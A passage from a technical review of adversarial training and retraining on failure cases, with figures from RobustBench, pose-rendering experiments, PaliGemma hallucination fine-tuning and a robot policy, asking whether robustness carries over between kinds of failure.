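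Gaps in the training data and misplaced boundaries are the other main explanations for the failures in earlier sections. Each of the three explanations predicts something a tester can check.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive features that people don't use | A new network trained on the failures, with their wrong labels, does well on ordinary photographs | The new network learns nothing useful |
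| A gap in the training data | Errors concentrate in a group that is rare in training, and become less frequent when the developer adds examples of it | Errors remain as frequent after training covers the group densely |
| A misplaced boundary | Errors form a band beside the true boundary between classes | Errors are scattered among correct answers, far from any true boundary |

Pixel patterns at least partly pass the relabelling test. A gap in the training data better explains the failures on overturned buses, because Alcorn and colleagues found nothing similar in the training photographs they checked. But adding failing poses to the training data did little to help with new objects, so the gap may involve each object's shape as well as its pose. The best support for the ground-truth boundary theory comes from the two boxes of points.

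Planting the cause of a failure gives firmer evidence than inferring it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays with three planted faults, then searched for the slices where they failed. One classifier learned to detect enlarged hearts from a set in which only 2% of the positive examples were side views. When the search used only the images, 62% of its ten top-ranked pictures belonged to the planted slice, compared with 30% of errors overall. For a classifier trained on partly wrong labels, both figures were 67%, so the search added nothing. Gaps in the data may therefore be easier to find this way than wrong labels.

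The explanations can also overlap, because a boundary may be misplaced where training examples are scarce. To separate them, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with 1,000 extra pictures from the failing group and the other with 1,000 extra pictures drawn at random, and compare their failure rates on new pictures from the group. A much lower failure rate for the first copy would suggest a gap in the training data.

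The relabelling test would also work on natural failures. A tester could label DASH's photographs of beads "leopard", do the same for the other objects DASH covers, and train a new network on the result. If the network then recognised real leopards, the photographs of beads would contain features that help to identify leopards. The tester would still have to check whether people use those features too, since people can also see spots.

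## Whether retraining carries over from one kind of failure to another

Developers also retrain models on failures to fix them. The fix is of little use if it covers only the images the search found, because a deployed model will receive others. It may extend to new examples of the same kind of failure, and might even extend to a different kind. For example, retraining a model to resist adversarial pixel patterns might also reduce its errors on images of overturned buses.

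### Training against a search

Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard pixel attack, also built the standard defence on it. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even for the worst pattern within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is a failure search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

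1. Take a batch of training photographs.
2. Keep the weights fixed, and run PGD on each photograph to find a pattern that raises the loss.
3. Keep the patterns fixed, and adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered photographs falls.
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh because the network has changed.

Training with seven steps of PGD takes about eight times as much computation as usual, because each batch needs seven gradient computations for the search and one to update the weights.

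RobustBench scores defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original tests had overstated accuracy by more than ten points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under PGD, a weaker attack, with the same budget. The table shows averages, and its last column compares each model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

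| Test and budget | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because an attack tailored to a particular defence may do better than AutoAttack.

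The last column shows roughly how much adversarial training lowers a model's score. About half of the defended models have no undefended version with a published score, so Bunzel compared them with a related network. With exact matches only, the drop on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points, while the first CIFAR-10 figure rises slightly to 7.92. For standard ImageNet designs, the undefended scores come from the original training recipes even where better recipes exist, so the real drop may be larger. One defended ImageNet model scores 0.39 points higher than its undefended counterpart, probably because it was trained with a better recipe.

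### Where the cost comes from

A linear model shows why accuracy falls. Suppose that feature $i$ of a picture agrees with the right label by an average amount $\mu_i$, and that the model gives it a positive weight $w_i$. The average margin in favour of the right answer is then $\sum_i w_i\mu_i$. An attacker who can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ reduces it to

$$\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon).$$

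A feature with $\mu_i = 0.02$ helps an ordinary classifier. An attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) makes its contribution negative, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Thousands of such weak features can together carry a lot of information, which the defended model loses. These are the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

This calculation also gives a reason to doubt that the defence will help with natural failures. Adversarial training keeps a feature that is strong compared with the perturbation budget, even if the feature is unreliable when the scene changes. The yellow of a school bus is a strong feature, so a defended model can rely on it as much as before and still fail when snow covers the bus.

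Most natural changes also far exceed the budget. When a bus moves, pixels on its outline might change by 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the training covered changes of 4 or 8.

### Pixel training tested on natural failures

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural. Because better classifiers tend to do better on everything, they compared each model's accuracy under a condition with the accuracy its ordinary test score would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including pixel attacks, often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Models generally lacked robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases.

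*OODRobustBench* (2023) tests only whether a defended model still resists pixel attacks when the photographs come from a new distribution. Across 706 defended models and 23 such shifts, resistance dropped sharply, but the models most robust on familiar photographs also tended to be the most robust on unfamiliar ones. Robustness to pixel attacks therefore partly carries over to other photographs, though this is much weaker than protection against the natural changes themselves.

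The 2026 audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* reports a result consistent with the one from 2020. Versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A. The comparison lacks the correction that Taori and colleagues used, so the lower score may only reflect the general loss of accuracy.

#### Two Inception networks

Song and colleagues ran Adversarial Scenario Attack, their search over written edits, on two adversarially trained networks. It fooled an Inception-ResNet-v2 in 95.87% of cases and an Inception-v3 in 97.69%. The rates for the six networks without adversarial training ranged from 77.90% to 94.10%. This might suggest that adversarial training on pixel changes makes natural failures more common.

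This evidence is weak because the two networks were poorly defended to begin with. The Inception-ResNet-v2 had ensemble adversarial training, a 2018 method that takes many of its altered pictures from one-step attacks on other networks. The Inception-v3 had ordinary adversarial training on one-step failures. Neither was trained on PGD failures, and Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. CGAttack, one of the older query attacks in the comparison, fooled the defended Inception-v3 51.82% of the time, more often than it fooled any of the six ordinary networks. Most of those six have newer designs, and none is an Inception, so the age of the design could account for part of the difference.

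The same work allows a fairer comparison, because Song and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-v3 on pictures and instructions that the search found by attacking three other networks.

| Source of the edits | Ordinary Inception-v3, same pictures | Defended Inception-v3, same pictures | Ordinary Inception-v3, instructions reused on new photographs | Defended Inception-v3, instructions reused on new photographs |
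|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 57.3% | 62.3% | 53.65% | 58.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 63.3% | 53.93% | 57.77% |
| Vision Mamba | 57.1% | 61.6% | 52.00% | 55.60% |

The defended network made more errors in every case, by 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points, so the table shows no sign of protection. It doesn't show that the defence did harm, because a small loss of ordinary accuracy could produce a gap of that size.

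The same networks were also tested on pixel patterns made by attacking other networks. Patterns that MCGAttack made on Swin fooled the ordinary Inception-v3 42.2% of the time and the defended one 27.9% of the time. With patterns from CGAttack, the rates were 16.5% and 35.8%. The defence therefore didn't reliably help even against pixel attacks. A better test would run the edit search on a network from the top of RobustBench and on an undefended network of the same design, then count the new errors in each.

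### Retraining on odd poses

In most experiments on natural failures, researchers collect failures, add them to the training data and retrain the model, without searching again as the weights change. The retrained model may therefore have new failures that nobody has looked for.

Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus renderings of objects in poses that had fooled Inception-v3. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 confidently misclassified renderings, set 50 aside for checking, and added the rest to the training set as a new class. The network therefore had two labels for a school bus, one for ordinary photographs and one for the misclassified renderings, and either counted as correct. It still classified 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, which is normal for AlexNet.

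They then rendered a million random poses of each object. On the trained objects, the retrained network's median error rate was 6.7%, compared with 99.67% for a standard AlexNet. On seven new objects from the same classes, the rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Errors on the new objects made with a confidence of 70% or more also fell, from 48.2% of poses to 33.3%.

The 6.7% error rate probably overstates what the network learned about the trained objects. Unlike ordinary photographs, every rendering had the same plain grey background. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could have used the background to separate the 30 new classes from the other 1,000, then told the objects apart by something other than shape, such as colour. The 89.2% error rate on new objects is only a little better than the 96.7% expected from guessing at random among 30 labels.

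The test was also demanding, because the network was trained on odd poses of one school bus and tested on odd poses of a different one. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that many more 3D objects would help, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed at the time.

### Failures in a hundred dimensions

Madan and colleagues tested the same question in a cleaner setting, their two boxes of points. In 100 dimensions, they added 20,000 failures found by CMA-Search to 100,000 ordinary training points and retrained the model. The attack success rate stayed at 1.0, meaning the search still found a failure near every correctly classified point.

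They consider this unsurprising. The failures lie inside the training distribution, so adding them amounts to enlarging the training set by one-fifth, and robustness in their experiments required far larger increases. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their theory. If networks fail because training data is sparse near the true boundary, 20,000 points from that region should help more than 20,000 random ones. Either the region is too large in 100 dimensions for 20,000 points to cover, or the new network's errors are in places the old failures didn't reach.

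The success rate may also miss some progress. When Madan and colleagues increased the amount of ordinary training data, the failures first moved farther from the starting points, and the rate fell only once the failures were far enough away to leave the distribution. A retrained network's failures could also have moved farther away while the success rate stayed at 1.0.

The pose and boxes experiments measured different things, so their results differ less than they seem to. AlexNet's 6.7% is a failure rate on random poses. The networks in the boxes experiment were already right on more than 99% of random points before retraining, yet the search still found failures. Nobody ran a search on the retrained AlexNet, so it may still have a failure close to most poses it gets right.

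Madan and colleagues conclude that current defences are insufficient against in-distribution failures. A single round of retraining on artificial data is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues define it, involves searching for new failures throughout training.

### Retraining a model that hallucinates

DASH found hundreds of thousands of photographs in which PaliGemma reported an absent object. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of them. For each of 380 kinds of object, they used 200 photographs without the object (correct answer "No") and 400 with it (correct answer "Yes"). They held out one whole cluster per object for testing. If the training photographs for "leopard" included beads, for example, the test cluster would show something else that the model had mistaken for a leopard.

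Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma got none of the photographs in these reserved clusters right, because DASH had kept only the ones the model got wrong. After fine-tuning, it got 77.7% right, but it had become worse at recognising objects that were present. On Objects365, a collection of everyday scenes, the share of objects asked about that it recognised fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the "Yes" photographs were too easy because the object was large and prominent, while objects in Objects365 are often small.

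They repeated the fine-tuning, using photographs from the Objects365 training set as the "Yes" examples for that dataset's objects. Recognition on Objects365 rose to 73.0%, and accuracy on the reserved clusters was 57.6%. Part of the original gain therefore probably came from the model answering "No" more often. That can't explain the remaining gain, because the second version also recognised more of the objects that were present.

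The table shows how far the second version's improvement carries over to other tests. DASH-B contains none of the training photographs but covers the same kinds of object. The next three tests also cover objects or their relations, and the tests in the last two rows measure other abilities.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-B | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| AMBER, questions about whether objects exist | 93.2% | 95.4% |
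| R-Bench | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| POPE | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Captioning score, average of two tests | 101.0 | 99.2 |
| Questions about pictures, average of two tests | 70.4% | 69.5% |

The 56.4% is lower than the 62.0% on the DASH-B leaderboard because PaliGemma's accuracy on objects that are present differs between the two evaluations. Its accuracy on absent objects was only 26.4% in both, and fine-tuning raised this to 45.9%.

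Retraining thus helped with new photographs and even new contexts, as long as the kinds of object were familiar. Elsewhere the effects were small, some positive and some negative. A fairer test of carry-over would leave some of the 380 kinds of object out of retraining, as Alcorn and colleagues did with seven buses and other objects.

### Retraining a robot

Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the physical changes that Eva-VLA had found. Its failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% under the worst rotations, from 45.5% to 24.3% with the worst placement of an image on the table, and from 12.3% to 6.3% under the worst lighting. In normal scenes it rose from 4.0% to 5.0%, but with about 2,000 trials for each version, that difference could easily be chance.

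These gains are large and the drawback is small, but rotation remains a serious problem. The retrained robot failed more often under the worst rotations than the original did under random ones (35%). The gains also depend on whether the search ran again on the retrained robot, because the worst settings for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

The training and the tests used the same three kinds of change, so these results can't show whether any robustness carried over from one kind to another. Training one copy only on rotations, then testing it with spots of light and images on the table, would show that.

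### From natural failures to pixel attacks

Researchers have less often tested whether retraining on natural failures protects a model against pixel attacks. The main results of these four retraining experiments don't include a pixel attack on the retrained model. The nearest evidence comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who found that training on random noise gave little protection against the sign method. But random noise isn't a natural failure, and the networks were small.

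There is a geometric reason to expect natural retraining to do little against pixel attacks. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values and can change in that many independent directions, but a small change of pose can move it in at most six. Suppose that retraining made the loss flat in those six directions and left the others alone. If the pixel gradient had no special tendency to point along the six, it would lose about 0.004% of its squared length, and a pixel attack would work almost as well as before. Real retraining changes the whole network, however, and could have wider effects.

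Running PGD on PaliGemma before and after fine-tuning would show whether retraining carries over to gradient-based attacks for that one model. The test would need a control model trained for just as long on ordinary photographs, because any further training might change the result.

| Trained on | Tested on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel failures on CIFAR-10, the most robust model | Pixel attacks with the same budget | 75.28% accuracy, up from 45.8% for a 2017 model under a weaker attack |
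| Pixel failures, Inception-v3 | Edits of background, weather and material | No improvement; 3.6 to 6.0 points more errors than the ordinary network |
| Pixel failures, CLIP | Natural photographs in ImageNet-A | No improvement; lower accuracy than ordinary CLIP |
| Odd poses of 30 objects | New poses of the same objects | Error fell from 99.67% to 6.7% |
| Odd poses of 30 objects | Seven new objects of the same classes | Error fell from 99.81% to 89.2% |
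| 20,000 failures in 100 dimensions | A new search in the same space | No improvement; attack success rate stayed at 1.0 |
| Photographs that cause hallucinations | New clusters for the same kinds of object | Accuracy rose from 0% to 57.6% |
| Photographs that cause hallucinations | POPE | No improvement; accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4% |
| Rotations, lighting and images on a table | The same kinds of change | Failures fell by a third for rotations and by about half for the others |
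| Random pixel noise | One-step pixel attack | Error fell from 89.4% to 86.2% |
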